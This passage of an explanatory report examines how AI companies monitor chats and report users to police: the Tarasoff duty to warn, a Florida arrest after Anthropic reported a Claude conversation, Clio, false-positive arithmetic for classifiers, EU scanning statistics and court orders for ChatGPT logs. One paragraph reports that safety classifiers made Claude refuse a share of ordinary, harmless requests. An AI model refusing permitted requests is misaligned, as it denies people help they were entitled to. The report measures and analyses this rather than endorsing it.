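The second claim could succeed without any general duty to report users, because manufacturers can already be held liable for dangerous products. It also alleges that OpenAI helped cause the attack, and courts are more willing to impose a duty on someone who helped create a danger than on someone who only learned of it. But the families would have to show that the chatbot's answers contributed to the attack. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects that the causes of an atrocity are often unclear and that the suits are really an attempt to regulate speech.

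### The therapist's duty to warn

The duty alleged in the negligence claim resembles one that US courts have placed on therapists for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. The officers let him go because he seemed rational, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents before Poddar killed her two months later.

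In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court allowed Tatiana Tarasoff's parents to sue. People normally have no legal duty to control another person's behaviour or to warn those it endangers, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

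The comparison between OpenAI and a therapist is weakest on their relationship with the person who may be dangerous. A therapist accepts a patient, examines them, and can ask questions or arrange treatment. OpenAI's reviewers never meet the user and have no clinical responsibility for them. The families can still point out that employees read the conversations, assessed the danger and closed the account. They don't need to claim that ChatGPT was the shooter's therapist. A court could base a duty on what the employees knew, although this would extend *Tarasoff* beyond the therapist-patient relationship that justified it.

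Scale is the next difficulty. A therapist may have a few dozen patients. If only one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users wrote something that called for a proper assessment, OpenAI would have 9,000 cases a week. This rate is hypothetical, but even a very low rate would produce more cases than experts could assess as carefully as a therapist would.

How serious this is depends on which half of the *Tarasoff* rule a court or legislature adopts. If OpenAI were liable whenever it *should have* recognised a danger, it would have to search every conversation as thoroughly as it could, and any missed threat might lead to a lawsuit. If it were liable only when its reviewers had *actually* found a serious danger, its duty would grow with the number of cases they read rather than the number of users. The narrower rule is more practical, but it would reward a company for employing fewer reviewers or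 telling them to write less down. Lawmakers could deal with that by setting minimum standards for review, but that would make some monitoring compulsory.

Even therapists now have a narrower duty than the 1976 judgment suggests. Since 1985, California has held them liable for failing to protect others only if a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Smith v Jones* (1999), which concerned a psychiatrist hired by a defence lawyer. It allowed disclosure of information covered by lawyer-client privilege if an identifiable person or group faced a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury.

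OpenAI's "credible and imminent" test is oddly close to the Canadian test for disclosing what clients tell their lawyers. The court set a high bar because the law protects those conversations more strongly than almost any others. ChatGPT users have no such privilege, and OpenAI's staff may already read their chats for other reasons. If lawmakers adopted the duty to warn without the confidentiality that surrounds it, users would be subject to an exception to a protection they don't have.

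Some evidence also suggests that a duty to warn can backfire. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014) compared US states that adopted such laws at different times and found that compulsory versions increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He suggested that patients may avoid treatment or hide violent thoughts, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients. This is a single study of therapists, and a chatbot does not offer the treatment that those patients lost. Still, it gives some support to OpenAI's concern that people will stop talking if they expect to be reported.

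A limited version of the duty would therefore fit an AI company best. It would begin when a human reviewer found a serious threat to an identifiable person or group, whether or not the attack seemed imminent. It might still not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI has not disclosed whether the user named a person or a school.

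## The Florida arrest after a conversation with Claude

In late September 2026, sheriff's deputies in Florida arrested a woman at her home after Anthropic reported her conversation with Claude to the police. OpenAI's critics blame it for not reporting a user who later killed eight people. There was no attack in the Florida case, and it is unclear whether the woman had threatened anyone in the legal sense.

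### The messages, the arrest and the charge

The 30-year-old woman from Bonita Springs allegedly wrote to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September that she was about to "shoot up the sheriff's", meaning the Lee County Sheriff's Office. At 1:07 the next morning she allegedly wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done" and said she had got a new gun that day. The wording and times come from the arrest report, as reported in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026).

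Investigators wrote in that report that Anthropic's platform monitors chats for key phrases and potentially threatening content. It flagged the messages and, because they were so severe, sent them to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that deputies detained the woman without incident and an intelligence detective took over the case. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said the woman later explained that she uses AI like a "diary".

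The authorities charged her with a felony on 30 September, according to court records that Constantin cites. The charge, under section 836.10 of Florida's statutes on written or electronic threats, carries a maximum penalty of 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. By early October the court had appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. No court had tested the allegations by then.

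Anthropic had not commented publicly on the case by 5 October. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) points out that the account of the flag and the human review therefore comes from the arrest report, although it resembles Anthropic's general description of its safeguards. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary, then Anthropic reported an entry* (2026) goes further and says the reviewer found the threat credible. Investigators mentioned only how severe the statements were, which does not show that the threat was credible, since a message can describe something terrible and still be an obvious joke.

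### Anthropic's rules for reading and reporting chats

By default, Anthropic's employees cannot open users' conversations. Anonyome's *Claude privacy*, a guide from a privacy software company, quotes this rule and lists the exceptions: user consent, legal compliance, and safety review of flagged content. The Florida conversation would fall under the safety review exception.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes stricter controls that apply only to organisations that had previously arranged for Anthropic to retain none of their data. Under these controls, only a small set of approved reviewers can open retained conversations, and a log that they cannot alter records each time they do so. The document doesn't show that the same controls covered the Florida woman's account.

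Anthropic may keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. It may also use the conversation to improve its models, for example at detecting harmful content, even if the user has opted out of training. That rule appears in the July 2026 privacy policy. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to company policies, compares this version with the January one.

Two of Anthropic's published policies cover giving data to the police. The privacy policy in force in September lets Anthropic share data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The policy on government requests is narrower and normally requires valid legal process, such as a warrant. The only exception is for an emergency that may cause imminent physical harm or death, if prompt disclosure may prevent it.

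The broader privacy policy is a more likely basis for Anthropic's disclosure than the emergency exception, which Dellinger assumes it used. That exception is part of a policy on how to answer requests, but in Florida Anthropic apparently contacted the police first. Unlike OpenAI's published threshold, the privacy policy does not require the harm to be imminent. It covers only when Anthropic is permitted to disclose a chat, and the company does not appear to have published the test its reviewers use to decide whether they should.

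The January version already allowed disclosure if Anthropic determined it was necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes the July changes as adding "clarity" about when it may share data. That description is fair for threats to people but less fair for harm to property, which the January wording did not mention.

Anthropic's statistics don't show how often it reports users over threats. It received no emergency requests from governments in the second half of 2025, but that figure excludes referrals Anthropic makes on its own, according to an article from the technology site Tom's Hardware quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). For the first half of 2026, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts and 15,079 reports to NCMEC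 about child abuse, but no total for threats of violence. According to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article, Downing's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* (2026), this was at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. That count may include other companies' chatbots.

### How Clio studies conversations in bulk

Anthropic also analyses chats to learn what people use Claude for, with a system called Clio that is meant to spare employees from reading individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described the method in *Clio* (2024):

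1. A language model reads each conversation in a large sample and extracts its main features, such as the language and the topic. It also writes a short summary, with instructions to omit names and other private details. The chat about the brother and the borrowed car might become "user is angry with a relative over a damaged vehicle".
2. Software turns each summary into a series of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar.
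3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
4. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, so that "disputes with relatives" might appear under "personal advice". Analysts browse these categories and descriptions.

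According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, employees have no access to the raw conversations in this kind of research.

Clio would be a poor tool for finding the Florida messages, because one person's threat against one sheriff's office would probably be lost in a general summary or belong to a group too small to keep. A system that enforces rules against a single account must instead pick out the rare conversation, preserve the exact words and connect them to a user whom the company can ban or report.

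The two kinds of monitoring overlap, however. Anthropic's promise about raw conversations covers research and aggregate analysis, but the 2024 paper also describes using Clio for safety work. In one case, Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam, and Anthropic removed the accounts. A language model also has to work out what each conversation is about before Clio can group it. The EU's interim regulation would not allow this step with private messages.

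### Whether a message to a chatbot can be a threat

A threat typed to Claude leaves the writer's device, as a text message does. But a text message reaches another person, who may be frightened by the threat, while a conversation with Claude, like a paper diary, may never be read by anyone else.

Florida's statute makes it a crime to send, post or transmit a threat to kill or injure someone "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". It does not require the target to see the threat. Prosecutors have a straightforward argument that the statute applies, because the woman transmitted her words to Anthropic's servers, where staff could view flagged chats and, according to the arrest report, did.

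In *J.A.W. v. State* (2016), a Florida appeal court overturned a finding against a student who had tweeted about shooting up a school, because the student had not sent the tweets to anyone threatened in them. Florida's legislature has since removed that requirement, and prosecutors can argue that lawmakers meant to cover threats that the target never sees. But the student's tweets were public, and the change does not show that lawmakers were thinking of words written to a machine.

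The defence can answer that the prosecution's reading is far too broad. Webmail providers can open unsent drafts, and many note-taking apps store text that their makers can read. If "may be viewed" includes any text that a provider's staff could open, an angry note that nobody was meant to see could be a felony. Florida law requires courts to interpret unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. In *O'Leary v. State* (2013), a Florida appeal court treated a Facebook post as a sent threat partly because people post on Facebook to communicate with other users. That reasoning does not fit a conversation with a chatbot, which involves no other person.

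Three legal experts had criticised the statute before this case, in WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022), about a child arrested under the same law. They called the law poorly written and said it lacked elements that protect constitutional rights. The Lee County Sheriff's Office had arrested more than 50 other children under it since 2016.

The constitutional problem may matter more than the wording of the statute. The First Amendment protects even violent speech unless it falls into a narrow exception, such as the one for "true threats". A true threat is a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see the words as threatening violence.

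A person who sincerely believes that nobody will read a message has a strong defence under that rule. Prosecutors could point out that Anthropic's policies disclose safety reviews and reports to the police, but few people read such policies closely. A message in which the woman acknowledged that Anthropic might report her would be much better evidence of what she believed.

Older federal cases have dealt with violent words that the writer did not send to the target. In *United States v. Alkhabaz* (1997), a student and another man had exchanged emails about abducting and torturing young women. The appeal court held that the emails were not criminal threats, because the men had not written them to achieve anything through intimidation. Not all courts have accepted that test, and it does not bind Florida's courts. Those emails had also reached another person. No US appeal court appears to have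 decided whether words typed only to a chatbot can be a true threat.

In *United States v. Hayes* (2000), a postal worker had told his therapists that he wanted to kill his supervisor. One of them warned her, but the therapists could not testify about what he had said in treatment, so the appeal court upheld the dismissal of the criminal case against him. No such privilege protects what users tell Claude, so Anthropic's report can both alert the police and supply the main evidence for a prosecution.

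The result would have been almost the reverse if the woman had sent her messages to a friend by webmail. It would have been much easier to argue that she had communicated a threat to another person, but in the EU, the interim regulation would not have allowed the webmail company to search for the threat.

### Venting, planning and what the police could check

Marceno defended the arrest by saying that police must take threats made with AI seriously, and warned users that "you are never truly anonymous". The warning is true but doesn't quite address her diary explanation, which was about who would read her words, not whether anyone could trace them. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, sees a "genuine tension" between privacy and the duty of AI companies to prevent violence, and gives Anthropic some credit for trying to avoid another Tumbler Ridge. A Slashdot reader disagreed,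 mocking the report as protection from "thought crimes".

Anthropic had good reason to worry, because the first message named a target and a time, and the second mentioned a weapon. The arrest report describes both messages as flagged, which suggests that Anthropic reported them after the second. By then, almost 20 hours had passed since she wrote that she was about to attack, and she had apparently not done so. That makes the first message look more like venting, but a new gun would make it riskier to assume so.

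Violent language on its own is weak evidence of a plan, and attackers often give no direct warning. In *Homicidal Fantasies* (1993), Kenrick and Sheets found that most of the university students they surveyed, both men and women, had fantasised about killing someone. For *Assassination in the United States* (1999), Fein and Vossekuil studied 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, public figures in the United States. Fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police beforehand. Investigators who assess threats therefore look for preparation, such as buying a weapon, studying a building or rehearsing an attack.

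The most useful fact to check was whether she had bought a gun. If she had not, that would support her diary explanation. A purchase would be more worrying, though buying a gun is legal and common in Florida and would not prove a plan. Elsewhere in the conversation, questions about when deputies changed shifts would suggest planning, and months of similar outbursts that came to nothing would suggest venting. Claude's replies could show whether she had raised the idea herself. She ended her second message by swearing at "you", and it is hard to tell whether she meant Claude, the sheriff's office or someone at Anthropic who might be reading.

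Evidence of planning would not necessarily prove the threat charge against her. Someone who plans a shooting in a private diary is dangerous but may not have threatened anyone. Sending a deputy a threatening message may be a crime even if the sender is bluffing and has planned nothing. So the more convincing her diary explanation is, the weaker the threat charge, even if she was dangerous.

The police could have acted on Anthropic's report without a threat charge, by visiting her and investigating. Florida also lets police ask a court for a risk protection order, which temporarily takes guns away from a dangerous person without proof of a crime. These steps would have been a better first response to words she may have expected nobody to read, unless the investigation found preparations for an attack or evidence that she knew a person would read her words.

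## How often automated flags are wrong

When the content a classifier is meant to detect is very rare, almost all of its flags can be wrong even if it classifies almost every message correctly. The following example uses illustrative numbers.

Suppose a company scans one billion messages, 1,000 of which are abusive. Its classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the abusive messages, or 900, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Because almost all the messages are harmless, this produces about a million false positives, and fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

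If the company searches only for known images, with an error rate of one in a billion and the same 90 per cent catch rate, it would expect only about one false positive alongside its 900 correct flags. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), the second official evaluation of the temporary scanning law, cites an even lower estimate of at most one error in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used hash-matching tool.

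Human review helps the weaker classifier, but less than one might expect. If reviewers clear 99 per cent of its false flags and keep 95 per cent of the true ones, they pass on 855 abusive messages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 8 per cent of the messages they pass on are abusive. They also have to read about a million harmless private messages to do this. A second team with the same skill could raise the share to about 89 per cent, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first team's, which is unlikely if both teams follow the same instructions.

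The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the share of messages that are abusive, *c* is the share of abusive messages the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags. Human review multiplies *p × c* by the share of true flags that reviewers keep, and *(1 − p) × f* by the share of false flags they keep. For half the flags to be right before review, *f* must be about equal to *p × c*. In the example, that is 0.9 in a million, less than a thousandth of 0.1 per cent.

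It is plausible that only one in a million scanned items is abuse material. Microsoft told the Commission that it checked 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or fewer than three per million. LinkedIn checked more than 24 million images and videos from the EU and found one. Both figures exclude anything the software missed.

The formula also shows how the false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that the software flags, differs from precision, the share of flags that are right. The Commission confuses the two when it writes that a classifier made by the child-protection group Thorn can reach 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". At 99 per cent precision, one flag in 100 is wrong, but calculating the false-positive rate also requires knowing how common abuse is in the material and how much of it the classifier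 catches.

### What companies told the Commission

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported to the Commission on their scanning in 2023 and 2024. None gave a separate error rate for each technology it used, and they calculated their overall rates in different ways.

| Company | What the company counted as errors | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Flagged items that reviewers did not confirm, as a share of flagged items | 1.14% | 0.54% |
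| Meta | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of items it acted on | 0.32% | 0.12% |
| Yubo | Cases flagged as grooming in which moderators took no action | 20% | 13% |
| LinkedIn | Account bans reversed, as a share of appeals | 0% | 0% |
| Microsoft | No rate, because it had too little data | – | – |

Google's figure for 2024 means reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items flagged by hash matching. This does not contradict the claim of one error in 50 billion, because Google did not say how many harmless items it had scanned. Some of the ten may also have correctly matched an image that should not have been on the list.

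Meta's rate counts a mistake only if the user appealed and Meta accepted the appeal. In 2024 users appealed decisions on about 76,900 items, and Meta restored about 1,800 of them. People wrongly accused of sharing child abuse images may be too ashamed to appeal, while guilty people may appeal anyway. Google reinstated 19 of the 216 accounts whose owners appealed that year, a much higher proportion than Meta. The Commission concluded that it could not interpret such differences without knowing why the companies had reversed their decisions. LinkedIn's figure of zero is weak evidence of accuracy because the company found only three images in two years.

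### What the Commission could not establish

The Commission wanted to know whether scanning had helped find children and convict offenders. Most governments sent some figures, but few had recorded which investigations began with a company's report. Greece listed 123 reports for 2024, while NCMEC counted 16,737 concerning Greece.

The governments' figures add up to 22,473 children identified in 2024. Germany accounts for 19,344, but its total includes cases that had nothing to do with the internet. Austria counted only children whom police had identified through NCMEC reports: 13 in 2023 and six in 2024. It received more than 18,000 reports in 2024. Austria's count is small, but a report can also stop someone from sharing images even if it doesn't lead police to a new victim.

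Estonia and Sweden were the only countries to confirm that their conviction figures covered only cases based on NCMEC reports. For 2024, Estonia listed four convictions and Sweden listed 14. These figures show how little is known about what happens to most reports. They don't prove that the reports were useless, because prosecutions can take years and Sweden counts only final judgments.

The Commission admitted that its data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on whether the temporary law was proportionate, but it found "no indications" that the law was disproportionate. It also concluded that voluntary reporting appeared to contribute significantly to protecting children. Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls it reckless to make the exemption permanent on such evidence. He is right that missing data can't justify a permanent law, though they aren't evidence that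 scanning fails either. The police who receive the reports value them, and the German detectives' union BDK says that a considerable share of investigations into abuse images begins with reports from companies.

### Why half of Germany's reports are not about crimes

Germany publishes the most useful figures on how police assess the reports. According to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025), the federal criminal police, the BKA, received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them relevant under German criminal law and the other 48 per cent not relevant.

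The share was similar in 2023. A parliamentary question published by the Bundestag (2025) lists 89,336 relevant reports out of 180,287 that year. That is slightly less than half, although the question describes it as slightly more. In June 2026 Meister reported that about half were still irrelevant. The BKA's workload has also grown, from 55,635 reports in 2020 to more than three times as many in 2023.

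Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the Bundestag for the Left party, called the irrelevant reports "Falschmeldungen", or false reports, and Meister's article uses the same word. The term suggests the software was wrong half the time, which the figures do not show.

The BKA's count of reports that are not criminally relevant includes both classifier mistakes and correct flags of pictures that are legal in Germany. For example, German law generally allows a couple who are both 16 to make and keep a sexual picture of one of them for their own use if both agree. US law can treat the same picture as child abuse material, so the company must report it when a classifier correctly flags it as a sexual image of a minor. The BKA then finds no crime. If the classifier instead flags a family's beach photo, it has made a mistake, but the BKA counts that report in the same category.

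So 48 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the share of wrong flags among reports that reached the BKA than to an estimate of it. It leaves out harmless messages that company reviewers read and dismissed. It also covers much more than private messages. According to the Commission's evaluation, only 36 per cent of NCMEC's reports concerning the EU in 2024 came from chat, messaging or email services.

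Vogtschmidt's underlying complaint is still serious. She argues that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors, the people scanning should protect. It makes little difference to the couple that the software was right. They did nothing illegal, and their picture has still passed through a US company, a US clearing house and a German police force.

Even when a report correctly identifies an offence, the suspect may be a child. UBSKM's *Zahlen und Fakten Sexualisierte Gewalt gegen Kinder und Jugendliche* (2026), a fact sheet from Germany's federal commissioner on child abuse, counts 34,819 suspects in cases involving child abuse images in 2025. Of these, 7,481 were children and 7,680 were adolescents, together 44 per cent. Many had filmed themselves or passed pictures on without thinking.

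A report can also be "criminally relevant" without police finding an offender. In heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch says that the BKA forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times as a result of the 2024 reports. Several reports can concern one person, and police cannot trace every internet address, so the drop from 106,353 to about 16,000 does not measure mistakes. Without a breakdown, nobody outside the BKA can tell how much each reason contributes to the drop.

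### Tests of grooming detection

Grooming is harder to detect than known images, and companies now report it far more often. NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose from 7,691 in 2022 to 106,069 in 2024.

The best figure from a real service comes from Yubo, whose moderators in 2024 confirmed 87 of every 100 cases that its software had flagged as grooming. The Commission calls this "accuracy", but it is precision as judged by Yubo's own staff. It does not measure how many groomers the software missed.

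The Commission also cites a 2025 review of academic studies by Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues, which found that machine learning could detect grooming with up to 92 per cent accuracy. The research institute bidt concludes that the remaining 8 per cent of cases would be misclassified, which could produce hundreds of millions of reports. That does not follow, because accuracy depends on what share of the tested conversations involve grooming. In the example of the billion messages, a program that never flagged anything would find no abuse but would still be 99.9999 per cent accurate.

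bidt's other comparison is more useful. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson estimated in 2022 that a workable text scanner could wrongly flag no more than about 0.001 per cent of messages. With ten billion messages a day in the EU, reviewers would still have to read about 100,000 harmless ones every day. bidt contrasts this with an internal EU estimate, also from 2022, of 5 to 10 per cent for grooming. If that were a share of all messages, the software would wrongly flag at least 500 million a day. If it were a share of flags, the estimate would be close to Yubo's results.

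An independent competition in 2012 shows how much a good result can depend on the test. Inches and Crestani's *Overview of the International Sexual Predator Identification Competition at PAN-2012* describes a collection of chats by about 219,000 users, 254 of them sexual predators. The winning team's software flagged 204 users, of whom 200 were predators, giving it a precision of 98 per cent, but it missed 54 predators.

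About one user in 860 was a predator in that collection. If the figure were one in 100,000 and the software performed just as well, about 30 per cent of its flags would be right. The "children" in the predators' chats were also adult volunteers who had posed as minors to catch them. Real children may write differently, and a groomer may behave differently with them. Software has improved greatly since 2012, but the same doubts would apply to a modern classifier tested on the same kind of chats.

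### Detecting suicidal and violent intent in AI conversations

AI companies look for more kinds of danger than messaging companies do, and some of these dangers are much more common than others. OpenAI estimates that 1,500 in every million ChatGPT users express suicidal intent in a given week. The classifier from the first example would correctly flag 1,350 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other users, so about 57 per cent of its flags would be right. If one of those million users were planning an attack, a classifier with the same error rates would produce about 1,000 wrong flags and at most one correct one.

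This gives OpenAI another reason to treat the two dangers differently. Offering a crisis line to 1,000 people who don't need one does little harm, but sending the police to 1,000 people who have planned nothing would do a great deal.

Recognising suicidal language is also easier than predicting what someone will do. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies of software that used health records to predict suicide and self-harm. More than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classed as low risk. Of those classed as high risk, only about 6 per cent later died by suicide. AI companies usually lack health records, but they have the person's recent messages, which this software did not have.

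In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) had 13 clinicians rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude always gave direct answers to the questions rated very low risk and never to those rated very high risk. None of the three models reliably distinguished between the levels in the middle, where a reviewer would most need help. The study tested replies to single invented questions, not flags on real conversations, and today's models are much more capable.

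OpenAI has also published results for a task closer to screening. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that reads a written policy and judges whether a text breaks it. In OpenAI's own test, which applied several policies to each text at once, the larger version got every verdict right for 46.3 per cent of the texts, slightly more than GPT-5 did. A text counted as wrong if even one verdict was wrong, so the model would do better on a single policy. OpenAI also acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can outperform it.

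Anthropic has measured a related error on real traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tested classifiers that block help with dangerous weapons, which made Claude refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests. A later version, described by Cunningham and colleagues in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), refused only 0.05 per cent. At that rate, a billion requests would still lead to 500,000 refusals, nearly all of them probably of harmless requests. A mistaken refusal is easier to recover from than a mistaken report to the police, because the user can rephrase the question.

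There appears to be no public test of how well any company's system recognises violent intent in real chatbot conversations. Such a test would be hard to build because it would need many conversations whose writers really had planned attacks, and very few exist. Researchers can invent examples, but a model that recognises them may have learned only how researchers imagine attackers write.

### Why the number of referrals says so little

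OpenAI has said how many users it referred to the police in one quarter, but not how many conversations its software flagged, how many its staff reviewed or how many cases they dismissed. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether reviewers looked at 300 conversations or three million to make just over 200 referrals. Anthropic has published the number of appeals against account bans and how many succeeded. Those figures have the same weakness as Meta's, and a ban is a different decision from a referral.

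Published referral totals don't show how many of the people reported were planning violence, or how many such people were missed. Of two companies that each make 200 referrals a quarter, one might report 150 people who were planning violence and miss five, while the other reports ten and misses 50. A rising total would also be hard to interpret, because reviewers might just have become more nervous.

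To judge how accurate its referrals are, a company would need the police to tell it what they found after each one. Some results would still be ambiguous. If officers take away a man's guns and no attack follows, the referral may have prevented one, or he may never have meant what he wrote. Charges are a poor measure of accuracy, because prosecutors can charge someone over words alone, as they did in the Florida case. Police could record more useful facts, such as whether the person had a weapon, a target or a written plan. Companies could then publish totals without identifying anyone.

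Missed cases are even harder to count. In the first example, the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000 abusive messages, or one in every ten million messages it does not flag. Reviewers would have to read about ten million unflagged messages to expect to find one, which would be far more intrusive than the screening they were checking. Companies can instead plant invented conversations in the system and see whether it flags them. They can also search their records after an attack, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge, but this reveals a miss only if the attacker used the service and investigators learn the attacker's name.

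### What many conversations can add

A single message often gives too little information to judge a threat, so it makes sense to look at the user's earlier conversations. Someone who types "I could kill my brother for this" once is probably just annoyed. If the same person has also asked about the brother's working hours and how to buy a gun without a background check, the remark deserves attention, even if each conversation looked harmless on its own.

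In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT told him to seek help more than 100 times. If the parents' figures are right, the software detected many of the individual messages, but nobody acted on the increase.

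A user's risk of a false flag also rises with the number of conversations. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per conversation, a user who has 100 harmless conversations has almost a one in ten chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. A company could reduce the problem by requiring several flags before anyone looks, but this would not protect every user, because errors are rarely independent. A crime novelist will set off the same classifier week after week, and a nurse who asks about overdoses may too. Their repeated flags would look like a pattern of danger, although they would all come from the same mistake.

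Summaries of earlier chats, such as OpenAI's "safety summaries", can also carry mistakes forward. If a summary records that a user "described killing a relative" but omits that this was a scene in a story, it misleads the next model about the user. A reviewer who reads only the summary cannot detect the error. The reviewer could check the original conversation if the company still has it, but keeping years of private conversations for that purpose would create a larger store of sensitive text that staff could open and courts could demand.

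## When courts and police demand conversation logs

A court can order an AI company to hand over stored conversations, even in a dispute unrelated to the users who wrote them. US judges have ordered OpenAI to give lawyers for newspapers and authors 108 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Police and other agencies ask for far fewer conversations, but the number of requests is growing quickly. The rules governing these demands are older than chatbots, and most restrict governments and courts rather than AI companies.

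### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. Other news outlets and authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling them together. The plaintiffs asked for real conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduces their work.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep and separately store any conversation logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. One ChatGPT user asked to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang refused the request and rejected that description of an order to keep data for a lawsuit. OpenAI also fought the order. Its duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

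OpenAI may not have obeyed the order fully. In a July 2026 brief, the news outlets allege that the company kept deleting chats, including more than a million it was supposed to hand over (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Wang said in February that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. People who deleted a chat that summer can't be sure whether it still exists.

### From 20 million conversations to 108 million

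The New York Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The news outlets later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) describes the 20 million as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that left out business and education customers.

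OpenAI then offered instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million chats. The judges accepted that chats without any copied articles were also relevant, because OpenAI's defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

In December Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown how handing over the logs would endanger users' privacy, given the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting who could see the chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026.

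OpenAI had compared its users to people whose phone calls the authorities had secretly recorded. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker claim to privacy because they had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*, a law firm's summary, adds that Stein relied on the same two safeguards as Wang and on the reduction from billions of logs to 20 million.

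The limit of 20 million lasted two months. On 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these logs as "recently discovered" and reports that the two sides still had to agree on privacy safeguards.

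The two orders cover 108 million conversations in total. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* uses the same figure but calls it "a further 108 million", which could make readers think it is in addition to the first 20 million. The lawyers may have received a different number. The July brief discusses 78 million conversations that OpenAI had resisted producing, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell how those relate to the 88 million.

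Nobody in the courtroom represented the people who had written these chats. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had an interest in keeping evidence from its opponents. The Times and Wang could cite a different case in which, as OpenAI acknowledges, Anthropic had agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations.

### The limits of removing names

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable". Redacting less would preserve more of the evidence but leave in details that could identify someone.

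The best-known failure of this kind of anonymity happened in 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches with numbers in place of users' names. New York Times reporters soon identified one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches.

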